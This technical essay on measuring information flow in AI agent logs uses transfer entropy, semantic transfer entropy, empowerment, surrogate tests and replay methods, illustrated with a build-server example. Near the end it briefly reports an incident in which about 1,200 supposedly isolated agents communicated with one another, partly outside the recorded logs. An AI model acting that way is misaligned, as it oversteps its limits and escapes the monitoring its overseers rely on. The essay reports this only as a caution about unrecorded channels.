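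To estimate transfer entropy, which differs from the fitted strengths, an analyst can fit two models of the target, one with the source and one without it. The estimate is the log probability that the first model assigns to a record minus the log probability that the second assigns to the same record. This difference is exactly the pathwise transfer entropy if the models use the true rates, but an approximation if the rates are fitted. The analyst should calculate it on data that neither model was fitted to, because a model with more parameters always fits its own data at least as well.

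This approach assumes a shape that may be wrong. With the numbers above and no other triggers, the modelled number of replies to each message is random, with a mean of 0.9. The model therefore predicts no reply to 41% of messages and two or more replies to 23%, although the assistant never replies twice. It also predicts that a reply is most likely immediately after the message, before the assistant has had time to write anything.

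More flexible versions can fix both faults. Berghaus and colleagues include models in which one event lowers the rate of another, so a reply could suppress further replies, and models in which the influence peaks after a delay. They also trained a neural network on many simulated processes to estimate rates from new event sequences without retraining. On standard benchmarks, it matched models trained for each dataset. Running it with and without the source's events would supply the two rates in the transfer entropy formula, but good predictions of the next event don't guarantee an accurate ratio of those rates.

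Shorten and colleagues object to parametric methods in general because no known test shows whether a model has captured every dependence in the data. The 2025 study partly supports this concern. It compared the nearest-neighbour estimator with generalised linear models, a popular parametric method for neurons. The generalised linear models found more of the true connections when data were scarce, but produced many more false ones. In highly synchronous networks, they classified almost half of all possible connections as real. They also had an unfair advantage, because Shorten, Priesemann and colleagues tuned the models' settings using the known answer.

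Researchers have begun to use Hawkes models with language-model agents, mainly to control when simulated agents act. Deng and colleagues simulated news coverage of the Artemis II Moon mission. They collected 248 real articles from April 2026, grouped them by type of outlet into five categories, such as local television and business news, and fitted a Hawkes model to the times and outlet types of the first 198. In the simulation, this model determined when the next article appeared and which type of outlet published it. They also used the model to select up to three earlier texts for the prompt, with preference for recent texts from outlets with a strong fitted influence. A Qwen2.5 language model then wrote the article.

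Deng and colleagues compared the Hawkes selection with putting the three latest texts or three random ones in the prompt. They report that the Hawkes selection kept later articles closer in meaning to real coverage from the same period. The Hawkes model never used the text, so this suggests that timing alone can reveal something about which texts matter to which outlets. But the fit is probably fragile, because five kinds of outlet require 25 influence strengths and five background rates, which leaves fewer than seven articles per fitted number. A penalty on large influences reduces the risk of fitting chance patterns but doesn't remove it.

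*Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) used a Hawkes model for a similar purpose in simulated email networks, where agents that acted too often produced unrealistic amounts of traffic. To correct this, the paper proposes combining a baseline rate that follows daily and weekly rhythms with a temporary increase after each agent's own recent activity. The language models handle responses to other agents' emails, so the Hawkes model includes no influence between agents.

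Both studies use a Hawkes model to set the agents' timing, so neither shows that agents left to themselves follow such a model. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), which studied replies between AI agents on the social network Moltbook, mainly measures how often a post gets a direct reply and how quickly. It interprets the data using the idea that recent activity makes further activity more likely, but doesn't claim that a Hawkes process generated them. The same caution seems sensible for the build server, where the distribution of reply delays would show whether a fading exponential is a reasonable fit.

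### Relabelling time

Exact event times still require a unit and a clock, but many choices of clock give the same total directed information over a session. Weissman and colleagues prove that this total stays the same under any fixed, continuous relabelling of time that keeps moments in order.

The rate formula shows why. Suppose an analyst uses a clock that runs ten times as fast during working hours as at night. In the new units, λ_x and λ_x|y both fall by a factor of ten during working hours, so their ratio at each event doesn't change. The integral over quiet stretches doesn't change either, because each stretch is ten times as long and the rates within it are a tenth as high. A reply that contributed 8.3 bits still contributes 8.3 bits. Only the average per unit of time changes, because the unit has changed.

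The clock has to meet three conditions. It must never stop, because a clock that paused overnight would put all the night's events at one moment and lose their order. Any limit on the history, such as "the last ten minutes", must be converted to the new clock so that it still covers the same events. The old times must also be recoverable from the new ones in both predictions, as they are if the clock follows a timetable fixed in advance. Even then, estimates from a finite log may differ slightly, because stretching some intervals changes which histories the nearest-neighbour method treats as similar.

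A token count fails the last condition because it depends on what the agent is doing. For example, the assistant that follows a load signal might also write 1,500 tokens per minute when the signal is busy and 500 when it is quiet. It makes 1.5 and 0.5 calls per minute in those states, so it makes one call per 1,000 tokens in both. When time is measured in tokens, the signal no longer helps to predict the next call, and the transfer entropy is zero.

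The same clock can also create a flow. Suppose instead that the assistant makes one call per minute in both states, while its token output still follows the signal. Calls now come at 0.67 per 1,000 tokens when the signal is busy and at 2 when it is quiet. Relative to the average of one call per 1,000 tokens, each call contributes log₂ 0.67 = −0.58 bits in the busy state and log₂ 2 = 1 bit in the quiet state. Half the calls happen in each state, so the average is 0.21 bits per call.

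| Clock | Calls follow the signal | Calls ignore the signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes | 0.19 bits per call | 0 |
| Tokens | 0 | 0.21 bits per call |

The token clock gives the wrong answer in both cases. Its speed depends on the signal, so relabelling event times with it adds information about the signal to the target's own record. Weissman and colleagues note that reversible transformations can change directed information, so they had to prove separately that fixed relabellings leave it unchanged.

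An extreme version of this effect is a standard tool in statistics. *A common goodness-of-fit framework for neural population models* explains the time-rescaling theorem, which turns any stream of events into one with a constant rate by running the clock faster when events are more likely. Statisticians use it to check a fitted model, because any pattern left in the rescaled events means the model has missed something. But the same rescaling would ruin a measurement of information flow. If the clock runs at the rate predicted from both histories, the rescaled events are equally likely at every moment, so the source's history can't improve the prediction of their timing.

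A count of calls is also a clock that depends on activity. It places every call one step after the last, which is why the estimate for the load signal was zero. An analyst who thinks token output matters can keep clock time as the index and add the token count to the histories of both predictions. The result then measures how much information the source adds beyond the token count.

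## Measuring the content of messages and tool results

Event times and event types omit the content of messages and tool results. The build server sends only two kinds of message, so the type "build failed" contains everything the assistant needs. Most tools return longer text. Suppose the assistant also requests a test report before each release. Every result has the label "test report" in the log, whether all tests passed or the payment tests failed. An analyst who keeps only this label will find that the reports provide no information about what the assistant does, even if the assistant bases every decision on them. Splitting the label into "report: passed" and "report: failed" works for a few known outcomes, but not for free text.

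Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, measured how much a single field can matter. They used simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent looks up an order. They altered one lookup result in the middle of each task and calculated how likely the model Qwen3-8B was to choose each of 17 possible next actions. In most tasks, the model was almost certain of its next action when it received the true result. The table covers the others:

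| Change to the lookup result | Most likely next action changed |
| --- | --- |
| Order status replaced with another valid status | 6 of 20 tasks |
| Payment method replaced with one that isn't the customer's | 0 of 16 tasks |
| Whole result replaced with an error message | 15 of 22 tasks |

A log might label the error separately, but it would give both false results the same label as the true one.

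### Semantic transfer entropy

Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, measure information flow from the text itself. Their semantic transfer entropy (STE) uses the standard formula, but takes its probabilities from a language model instead of counting how often each event type occurs. If Y is the source, X is the target and Z is everyone else in the conversation, then

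STE(Y→X) = average of [log₂ p(X's next message | past of X, Y and Z) − log₂ p(X's next message | past of X and Z)].

A language model can assign a probability to any text, so the analyst doesn't need to define types. The calculation has five steps:

1. Put the conversation in order, ending with the target's next message.
2. Run the model over this text and add up the log probabilities of the tokens in that message.
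3. Run it again, but prevent those tokens from using the source's recent messages. A model draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, and this step blocks the relevant connections.
4. Subtract the second total from the first and divide by the number of tokens in the message.
5. Average over all the target's messages that follow a recent message from the source.

Suppose the assistant writes that it is holding a release because the payment tests failed. If the model gives the word "payment" a probability of 0.5 with the test report and 0.001 without it, that word contributes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits.

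Goodall and colleagues hide the source's messages instead of deleting them because deletion would also change how the model processes every later message. But even when the text is hidden, other messages can still draw on it and pass on some of its content, which would make the measured flow too low.

Hiding text may also make the measurement show a flow that doesn't exist. In a separate experiment on student essays, Goodall and colleagues measured how well a claim's supporting premises predicted the claim. Hiding premises gave values more than 5 bits per token higher than deleting them. The researchers attribute the difference to the hidden text shifting the claim's position, and argue that this can't affect STE because both of its runs use text of the same length. But by their own definition, the runs with hidden premises also have equal lengths, so this explanation seems incomplete. Their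 results on persuasion show that hiding text doesn't always have a large effect, but the effect could depend on which text is hidden. Hiding an unrelated passage of similar length would be a useful check.

### Persuasion and therapy

The main test used 300 text conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. Three different scoring models gave these average flows, in bits per token:

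| Scoring model | Persuader to persuadee | Persuadee to persuader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | 1.70 | 0.05 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1.70 | 0.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.61 | 0.12 |

A flow of 1.70 bits per token means that the persuader's messages made each token of the reply about 3.2 times as likely, on a geometric average. With LLaMA, the flow was stronger from persuader to persuadee than the other way in 98% of conversations. LLaMA predicted both sides' messages about equally well when it could use the whole conversation, so a difference in overall predictability doesn't explain this result.

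The measured flow (STE) had no significant relationship with whether the person donated. It was lower in conversations where the persuader told personal stories, perhaps because a story gives little information about what the listener will write next. A question that invites a short, predictable answer could produce a large flow without changing anybody's mind. Likewise, a message could make an agent's replies easy to predict even if the agent refuses to act on it.

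The second test used 133 sessions of motivational interviewing, a style of therapy in which the therapist tries to draw out the client's own reasons for change. Experts had rated 110 sessions as high quality and 23 as low quality. The flow from therapist to client averaged 0.76 bits per token in the high-quality sessions and 1.62 in the low-quality ones (p = 0.024). This fits the researchers' prediction that poor therapists steer the conversation more. All three scoring models showed the same pattern, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance with Phi-3-mini. The evidence is modest because there were few low-quality sessions and they varied widely.

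### What message order leaves out

STE's time index is the order of messages. The formula describes the history as a length of time, but the experiments count it in turns, each a single message. For the persuasion conversations, Goodall and colleagues tried histories of 1 to 25 turns and compared each result with shuffled conversations. They chose 16 turns because longer histories added little. They used five turns for the therapy conversations, so the two sets of values are not directly comparable. They did not compare histories measured in turns with histories measured in clock time.

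A reply receives the same score whether it arrives after four seconds or four days, unless the text includes the time. Silence is not scored, because the average covers only messages that the target wrote. An assistant that answers every "build failed" message can therefore have the same STE as one that ignores half of them, if both write the same kinds of replies.

An analyst could combine the two approaches by measuring timing with an event-based estimator and the content of each event with STE. The content measurement would replace the type part of the earlier split between timing and type. Both parts must then use the same unit, such as bits per message.

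Dividing by the number of tokens also makes the result depend on formatting. In the running example, the build message provides 0.53 bits about whether the assistant will deploy or hold. If the tool call is 20 tokens long and everything except the decision is fixed formatting, that is 0.027 bits per token. Doubling the call's length with more formatting would halve this figure without changing the assistant's decisions or the number of bits per message.

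### When the source is a tool result

STE is easier to apply to agents than to people because a harness usually copies a tool result into the agent's context word for word. The analyst then knows exactly what text the model received, at least until the harness shortens the conversation, whereas a person may mishear or forget a message. But copying also causes difficulties.

Agents often repeat parts of a tool result in their next call. Suppose each build message includes a random seven-character code for the software version, with 16 equally likely values per character, and the assistant copies this code into its "deploy" or "hold" call. The code is unpredictable without the message, so copying it contributes 7 × 4 = 28 bits. The choice between "deploy" and "hold" contributes only 0.53 bits, so about 98% of the measured flow is copying. That information did pass from the message to the call,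 but it is almost no evidence of whether the message influenced the decision.

Scoring the choice of action separately from its details avoids this problem. Xu and colleagues measured uncertainty over the 17 possible actions instead of over tokens, partly because fixed formatting and copied details distort token-level measures.

Copying can also make a measurement miss a flow. If the assistant writes "the payment tests failed, so I should hold" before making the call, the call is easy to predict from the assistant's own words. Hiding the test report would then barely affect the prediction, even though the report determined the decision. The same happens when the agent saves a result to its memory file, or when a tool returns the same text several times and the analyst hides only one copy. The analyst can solve the first problem by treating the reasoning and the call as one target, but has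 to find and hide every copy to solve the other two.

*Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar calculation to decide which tools an agent should keep. The agent's own model scores the finished answer twice, with and without one tool's calls and results. If a later tool used the removed result, the method reruns the later steps. A tool's score is the change in average log-likelihood per token, averaged over many requests of the same kind.

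In a test with 15 tools, eight of them irrelevant, keeping only the highest-scoring tools improved the accuracy of all eight models by 3.8 to 25 percentage points. The researchers used correct answers to choose how many tools to keep, but not to score the tools. The improvement is good evidence that differences in likelihood can identify useful tool results. However, these differences show what the model relied on, not whether it was right to do so. Correct and incorrect answers often produced similar rankings.

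The method also scores a whole request at once, so a result that took an hour counts the same as one that took a second. If two tools return the same fact, both may receive low scores, because removing either result may change little.

### Scoring with the agent's own model

Goodall and colleagues used a separate model to score conversations between people. In another experiment, they had GPT-5-nano write 3,000 conversations between flexible and rigid speakers, and found slightly stronger information flow from the flexible speakers (0.52 versus 0.46 bits per token). They scored these conversations with LLaMA to reduce the risk of circularity, where a model's scores are influenced by patterns in its own writing.

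This concern matters less when the question is how an agent responds to its inputs. The agent's own model, given the original prompt and sampling settings, provides the actual probability of each reply. An outside model can only estimate that probability, and may miss an influence it can't interpret. The agent's own model can therefore be used for scoring, and it is the better choice for the prediction that includes the source.

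The prediction without the source is harder to compute. Transfer entropy requires the probability of a reply averaged over the messages the source might have sent. Hiding the message gives the probability of a reply when the message is missing, which can be quite different. If the build message is missing, the assistant may ask where it is instead of deploying or holding.

Suppose the model gives "deploy" and "hold" a probability of 0.01 each when the message is hidden. A reply that fits its message contributes log₂(0.9/0.01) = 6.5 bits, and one that doesn't contributes log₂(0.1/0.01) = 3.3 bits. The average is 6.2 bits, but the true transfer entropy is 0.53 bits. When the model's prediction with the message is exact, errors in its prediction without the message can only raise the average.

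Replacing the message works better than hiding it. The analyst can run the model once with "build passed" and once with "build failed", then average the probabilities it assigns to the reply. Since each build is equally likely to pass or fail, this gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the correct value. For longer text, replacements could come from similar moments in other sessions, but they must be plausible in context, and this method requires many more runs.

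All of this requires access to token probabilities, and hiding text also requires control over the model's attention. For models that offer neither, an outside scorer is the only option. Goodall and colleagues advise using the same scorer throughout a study, because absolute values from different models are not comparable.

### Empowerment

STE can measure flow towards the agent or away from it. Empowerment concerns only the second direction: how much an agent's actions influence the later state of its environment. In its original form, it is the largest amount of information that any way of choosing actions could send to the future state. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, instead measure the influence of the actions an agent actually takes:

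Effective empowerment = average of I(action now; future state | current state).

This resembles transfer entropy from agent to environment, but the target can be several steps ahead and the history includes only the current state. Song and colleagues convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then train two predictors to pick out the true future observation from a set of alternatives. One receives the current observation, and the other also receives the action. The difference between their scores gives the estimate.

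This method handles different descriptions of the same state better than counting each distinct text as a separate state. In a simple grid game with reworded observations, its typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for counting.

The researchers also tested the method on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, simulated websites and customer-service tasks. On one website, the agent had to find login details and enter them. Typing valid details scored 0.27 bits and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure reflects estimation error. The gap still suggests that the measure can detect when an agent gains access to something important.

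But varied responses don't always show control. In one group of customer-service tasks, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they made many different invalid tool calls and received many different error messages. As with copied codes in STE, a large amount of information can matter little in practice.

Empowerment requires a horizon, which Song and colleagues count in steps. They choose a future step at random, and the probability of choosing a step falls by a fixed factor with each step further ahead. They report using a factor of 0.9 to calculate the theoretical maximum, which puts the chosen step nine steps ahead on average. In their main comparisons, they vary the model, its prompting, its memory and the difficulty of the environment, but not this horizon.

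The horizon could matter a lot for an agent that waits. Suppose a deployment takes 40 seconds and its effects are invisible until it finishes. If the assistant checks every ten seconds, the result is four steps away, and 66% of the sampled futures are late enough to include it. If it checks every second, the result is 40 steps away, and only 1.5% of the sampled futures include it. Checking every second would therefore make the assistant appear to have much less influence, although it controls the same release in both cases.

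### Bipredictability

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, propose a measure that covers the whole loop. For an observation S, an action A and an outcome S′, bipredictability is

P = I(S, A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)].

This measure is the information that the observation and action together provide about the outcome, divided by the total uncertainty in all three. It can't exceed 0.5, because that information can't be larger than either the uncertainty in the outcome or the combined uncertainty in the observation and action.

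The dialogue test used 4,574 turns between a "student" model and three "teacher" models. Each turn produced a triple consisting of the conversation so far, the student's reply and the teacher's next message. The measure detected every type of disruption the researchers inserted, such as contradictions and sudden changes of topic. But it uses only how often each token appears, so it can miss the same differences in content that event types miss. For example, it may not distinguish "Deploy, don't hold" from "hold, don't deploy" because they contain the same words.

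Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, applied the measure to 21 trained programs controlling a simulated running robot. The programs averaged 0.33, compared with about 0.48 for a double pendulum, which takes no actions. They attribute the lower value to agency, because actions that depend on observations use up part of the total uncertainty.

The build server example suggests a simpler explanation for a value below 0.5. Let S be the build result, A the assistant's reply and S′ whether the release goes out. If each has two equally likely values and the reply alone decides the outcome, then P = 1/(1 + 1 + 1) = 1/3. The value is below 0.5 because the action adds its own uncertainty to the total. P is 1/3 whether the assistant obeys every message or tosses a coin, so bipredictability doesn't show whether the agent responds to its environment.

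The timescale also affects the comparison. The pendulum data had 1,000 samples per second, and a pendulum barely moves in a millisecond, so each state almost determines the next. With one sample a minute, a chaotic pendulum would be much harder to predict, and its score would probably fall. The researchers tried two combinations of bin size and window length, which gave averages of 0.476 and 0.473, but did not report changing the sampling interval.

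For the robot, they used windows of 300 steps. They acknowledge that window length and bin coarseness change the absolute values, and they leave a systematic test to future work. For the dialogues, they count time in turns, so pauses between messages have no effect.

The later dialogue study by Hafez and colleagues, which split each conversation into two records half a turn apart, uses a measure closer to transfer entropy. After accounting for one side's previous message, it measures how much of the remaining uncertainty about that side's next message is removed by the other side's latest message. The researchers sorted messages into two to four groups by meaning instead of counting tokens. When they replaced the latest message with one from another turn, the measured contribution fell by 87–92%, so most of it depended on which messages belonged together. They calculated the measure once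 for each conversation or pooled set of conversations. In a separate check of whether each side receives what the other sends, they tried windows of 1 to 50 messages, again counting messages instead of time.

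## Separating real flow from shared schedules and small samples

A positive transfer entropy can come from a third process that drives both the source and the target, or from a log so short that chance patterns look like information. Both problems can occur at all three timescales, though to very different degrees.

### A timer that wakes both

Suppose a timer wakes the build server and, about two seconds later, the assistant. Neither reads anything the other writes. The timer goes off at random, once every 20 minutes on average, and the assistant's delay varies evenly between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds. The server's past then predicts the assistant's wake-ups very well:

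| Timescale | Apparent flow from server to assistant, per wake-up |
| --- | --- |
| Exact times | 11.7 bits |
| One-second bins, three bins of history | 10.6 bits |
| Ten-second bins, one bin of history | 0.7 bits |
| Each of the assistant's wake-ups is a step | 0 |

The true influence is zero, so here exact times give the most misleading answer and the step count gives the right one. But the step count is right only because it discards timing, so it would also miss a real two-second reaction. It can also show a false flow if the timer starts a different routine at night. If the server runs longer tests and the assistant writes a report in that routine, the type of the server's event will predict the type of the assistant's event.

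A strictly regular timer causes less error. If it goes off exactly every 20 minutes, the assistant's last wake-up already predicts the next one to within a second. With exact times, the server adds only about 0.7 bits, and less if the history covers more of the assistant's past wake-ups.

As with the dashboard that displayed build results before the assistant received them, the remedy is to include the common cause's history in both predictions. For the timer, this requires a log that identifies it, and many logs don't. *TraceDance* (2026), which collected sessions from Claude Code and OpenClaw, reports that harnesses send system reminders and scheduled wake-ups to the model under the same "user" label as a person's messages. An analyst who trusts the label would attribute the timer's influence to the user. People wrote 74.8% of the inputs labeled "user" in Claude Code but only 30.8% in OpenClaw.

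*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collects 635,886 sessions of coding agents that run on GitHub's servers. Nearly all the session records include the kind of event that started the session, such as a comment or a failed automated test run. But they often lack the text that triggered the session, which may be hard to recover from the rest of the log.

### Working hours, rate limits and outages

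Programmers change code and ask questions mostly during the day, so builds and the assistant's replies rise and fall together even if they are otherwise unrelated. Working hours change these rates slowly, so the assistant's own recent activity already reflects much of the schedule's effect.

Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can make in a given time, slow several agents at once. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), scheduled jobs prompted agents on Moltbook about every 20 minutes. When sessions hit rate limits or ran short of server resources, the researchers restarted them by hand, which added another shared influence on timing. Some of the resulting flow may be real, because if two agents share a quota, heavy use by one delays the other even if neither reads the other's messages.

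Outages can silence every agent at once. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) studied a 44-hour shutdown of the whole platform. A step count skips such a silence but keeps the burst of activity afterward. According to *FailureAtlas* (2026), failures at a model provider can set off "retry storms", in which software keeps resending failed requests. If one agent retries one second after service returns and another after three, the first will seem to drive the second.

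Outages also tend to follow schedules. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) reports that web and cloud services now fail more often on weekdays and in the evenings, and suggests that new software releases are the cause. Adding the time of day to both histories would therefore account for some of the effect of outages, as well as the effect of working hours.

### The copying test

Even with the timer in both histories, an estimate from a real log is rarely exactly zero. Analysts therefore compare it with estimates from surrogate data, which is artificial data with the suspected flow removed. If the real estimate is higher than nearly all the surrogate estimates, they conclude that the flow is real. This works only if the surrogates remove the suspected flow and leave everything else in place.

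Shorten and colleagues tested this with two simulated processes that copy a third. The third process, like the timer, produces about one event per unit of time. One copy, like the server, repeats each event 0.25 units later, and the other, like the assistant, repeats it 0.5 units later. All the intervals vary slightly at random. The server's events always come shortly before the assistant's, but they add no information about them once the timer's events are known. Each estimate used 50,000 of the assistant's events.

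The traditional way to make surrogates is to shift the source's events in time, in this case by 200 to 300 units. The server's events then no longer line up with the assistant's, but they no longer line up with the timer's either. Let x be the assistant's next state, y the server's past, and z the pasts of the assistant and the timer. The shifted data follow

p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) × p(y),

whereas a true absence of flow only means that

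p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) × p(y | z).

The shift therefore tests the hypothesis that the server is unrelated to everything else, which is false even when no information flows from the server to the assistant. Without a flow, the transfer entropy is zero in theory for both the original and the shifted data, but in practice the estimator's error depends on how closely the server follows the timer. The estimates from the shifted data were substantially lower than those from the original data, so information seemed to flow from the server to the assistant.

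Shorten and colleagues' local permutation method creates surrogate data in which the server still follows the timer but has no additional link to the assistant. For each moment, it finds the ten other moments with the most similar timer and assistant histories, and uses the server's history from one of them. A moment two seconds after the timer went off therefore gets a server history from another moment about two seconds after it went off.

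They ran each test ten times:

| Method | Timer to assistant (real flow) | Server to assistant, given the timer (no flow) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact times with local permutation | found in every run | p-values spread widely, as they should |
| Bins with time shift | found in every run | false flow in every run |
| Bins with a corrected permutation | found in every run | false flow in every run |

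The last row shows that the binned estimate still fails with better surrogates. Shorten and colleagues attribute much of this failure to the binning. The reason is probably that the bins were 0.05 units wide, about the same as the random variation in the delays. A bin doesn't show exactly when the timer went off, so the server's event adds a little information about that moment, and therefore about when the assistant will act. The server does improve the prediction in the binned data, and a correct test will detect this. The same could happen with an agent's log that records the timer only to the nearest minute.

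Further tests used conditions closer to those of agents. In one, the inputs to a simulated neuron shared a firing rate that changed every half second, much as working hours change the rates of many events together. The binned method, using time-shifted surrogates and at least 1,000 target events, reported a flow from an unconnected source in every simulation. The event-based method kept the false alarm rate at the intended 5%, but it needed about 10,000 events to detect real connections reliably when it accounted for 6 or 12 other inputs.

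The other test simulated a strongly rhythmic circuit of three neurons from a crustacean, in which one neuron always fires shortly before another that it has no connection to. The binned method wrongly reported a connection between them in all nine simulations. The event-based method never made this mistake, although it missed real connections twice.

These results favour using exact times with local permutation whenever agents share a schedule. However, the simulations recorded every relevant process, and the cases where the method worked well had at least 10,000 events.

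### Small samples

Agent sessions typically have far fewer than 10,000 tool calls. In the Claude Code and Codex sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median was 25 tool calls, and only one session in a hundred had more than about 1,400. Richards and colleagues report an average of 45.6 tool calls per session. At that average, 10,000 tool calls would take about 220 sessions, and 50,000 would take about 1,100. An analyst who studies only one kind of call, such as "deploy", would need many more sessions.

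The tests on unrelated processes showed that plug-in estimates are too high for short logs. These estimates can't be negative, so when the true value is zero, any chance pattern pushes them upwards. *Inferring Information Flow in Spike-train Data Sets using a Trial-Shuffle Method* (2018) suggests that doubling the length of the recording roughly halves this error.

Kirkley (2025), in *Transfer entropy for finite data*, gives an approximate formula for two unrelated series. If each has C equally likely event types, the history covers k steps of the source and l steps of the target, and the log contains N predictions, the average estimate is about

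C^l × (C^k − 1) × (C − 1) / 2N nats.

For an assistant with two possible replies and one step of history for each process, this bias is 1/N nats for N replies, or 0.06 bits for a session with 25 replies. With three steps of history for each process, it is 0.4 bits even with 100 replies. An assistant that ignores every message could therefore seem almost as responsive as one with a true transfer entropy of 0.53 bits. In Kirkley's simulations with these settings, the estimate was about 35% of its maximum for series of 100 steps and 5% for series of 1,000.

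Kirkley corrects this by treating prediction as a way of sending data in fewer bits. Suppose somebody wants to send the assistant's replies to a person who already has the build messages. The sender can use the link between the two to shorten the transmission, but must first send a table showing how often each reply follows each message. Kirkley's "reduced" transfer entropy counts the bits needed to send this table, which the standard estimate leaves out.

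For example, suppose a session has ten "passed" and ten "failed" messages, and the reply matches the message nine times out of ten for each type. This example ignores the assistant's own past to keep the arithmetic short.

- *Without the messages.* The number of "deploy" replies can be anything from 0 to 20, so stating it takes log₂ 21 = 4.4 bits. Ten "deploy" and ten "hold" replies can come in 184,756 different orders, so stating the order takes 17.5 bits. The total is 21.9 bits.
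- *With the messages.* Stating the number of "deploy" replies for each type of message takes 2 × log₂ 11 = 6.9 bits. Stating which reply was the mistake for each type takes 2 × log₂ 10 = 6.6 bits. The total is 13.6 bits.

The messages save 8.3 bits, or 0.42 bits per reply. The same calculation for a session with weaker agreement gives a negative result:

| Replies that match their message | Standard estimate | Reduced estimate |
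| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 of 20 | 0.53 bits | 0.42 bits |
| 12 of 20 | 0.03 bits | −0.02 bits |

A negative value means that the messages save less space than the table takes up, so the log provides no good evidence of a flow. The analyst doesn't need surrogate data or a significance threshold. The correction matters less as the log grows, but in a short log it may hide a real but weak flow.

Kirkley also applied the reduced measure to a month of hourly air-quality readings from 18 stations in Hong Kong. It found 20 links between stations, while the standard method found 93, or 32 with a stricter threshold to account for the many pairs tested. The true number is unknown. Several dust storms that month may have created links by reaching many stations, and the correction doesn't remove the effects of such common causes. The correction also applies only to counted data, such as bins and steps.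 With exact times, the analyst can instead calculate the average estimate on surrogate data and subtract it from the original estimate, as Shorten and colleagues did.

### The price of pooling sessions

Combining sessions provides more events, but the agent may change from one session to the next. Zhu and colleagues' dataset covers 23 models. Richards and colleagues' larger dataset doesn't identify the model for a quarter of its sessions, and it often lacks the custom instruction files too.

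Such changes can create a false flow. Suppose that an old model deploys 90% of the time and a new one 10% of the time, both regardless of the build message. Suppose also that 90% of builds passed while the old model was in use, but only 10% have passed since. If the analyst pools equal amounts of data from each period, a "passed" message makes it more likely that the log entry comes from the old model, and therefore that the assistant will deploy. With one step of history for each process, the transfer entropy is 0.09 bits. The change of model acts as a common cause, just as a timer would.

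Pooling can also hide a real flow. If one model obeys the messages and another does the opposite, the two patterns may cancel out.

It is safer to estimate information flow separately for each version of the model and prompt, and then average the results. When making surrogate data, the analyst should swap histories only within a version. The analyst should also keep session logs separate, because joining them end to end makes the last event of one session part of the next session's past.

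When even a single version has too little data, the analyst can combine the results of significance tests. Riedl did this for the guessing groups with Fisher's method, which merges p-values from independent groups into one. Many weak results in the same direction can add up to strong evidence, but only that at least some of the groups contain an effect. Combining the tests also doesn't correct a bias they all share.

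### Rerunning the agent with an altered message

A more direct check is to rerun the agent with one part of its past altered. Several recent studies do this, mainly to find out why agents fail. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one document from an agent's search results and reruns the search from that step. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of the assistant's replies in a finished conversation and replays the user's later messages.

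For the build server, three alterations test different things:

| Alteration | What a change in the assistant's behaviour would show |
| --- | --- |
| "Failed" becomes "passed" | the content of the message affects the assistant's choice |
| The message arrives ten seconds later | its timing affects when or how the assistant acts |
| The message never arrives | the assistant acts because of the message |

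To test the effect of content, the analyst needs only the saved prompt and the model. Testing delays and removals usually also requires the harness and the timer, because the model replies when given a prompt, whether or not anything would have woken it. For the shared timer, the analyst would stop the server from waking and leave the timer running. If the assistant still wakes on time, the 11.7 bits did not come from the server's influence.

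One rerun is not enough to show whether a step affected the outcome. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) notes that models on a provider's servers can give different outputs for the same prompt, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Rerunning from an early step also repeats every later decision, and any of them can come out differently, so an irrelevant step can appear to matter.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) use a placebo to remove the effects of restarting and of lucky second attempts. They restore a failed run to a chosen step, replace one action, and let the same agent continue five times. For the placebo, they do the same with the original action, then subtract its success rate. An analyst could use the same design for messages. If five reruns with "failed" all produced a "hold" and five with "passed" all produced a "deploy", the evidence would be fairly strong,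 since dividing these ten replies at random into two groups of five would give such a clean split only once in 126 times.

Ten reruns can reveal an influence that would take many logged sessions to detect. But they cover only one moment, and the assistant may respond differently at others. To estimate an average effect, the analyst would have to repeat the test at many moments sampled from the log.

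Restoring the environment can be harder than rerunning the model. Shah reasonably leaves out real tools with side effects, since rerunning a "deploy" would release the software again. A simulated server avoids this problem. Replaying recorded results instead can produce contradictions, such as a "deploy" followed by "release blocked".

Even simulated environments don't always return to the same state when the same actions are replayed. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) replayed 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for testing agents, by rerunning the agent's recorded code without calling the model again. With the original settings, 42 runs reproduced the same outputs, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before every step raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches were harmless differences in the expiry times of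 login tokens.

Replays with matching outputs can still differ in state. In one case, two replays had produced the same outputs and database contents, but after the same logout command, an earlier login still worked in only one of them. A hidden difference like this in the environment could be mistaken for an effect of an altered message. Running the placebo through the same restoration procedure several times makes this mistake less likely.

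### Channels missing from the log

All these checks are weaker when the log omits a channel. An unrecorded channel can hide real influence, and it can also create a false flow. For example, if two agents read the same unrecorded file, the one that reads it first will seem to drive the other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review of an incident at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated, and the investigators' data missed a small fraction of that communication.

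Changing the timescale can't recover events that nobody recorded. Local permutation can't account for an unrecorded common cause either, because it matches moments only by their logged histories. Shorten and colleagues leave open how well their method would work on larger networks with hidden influences.

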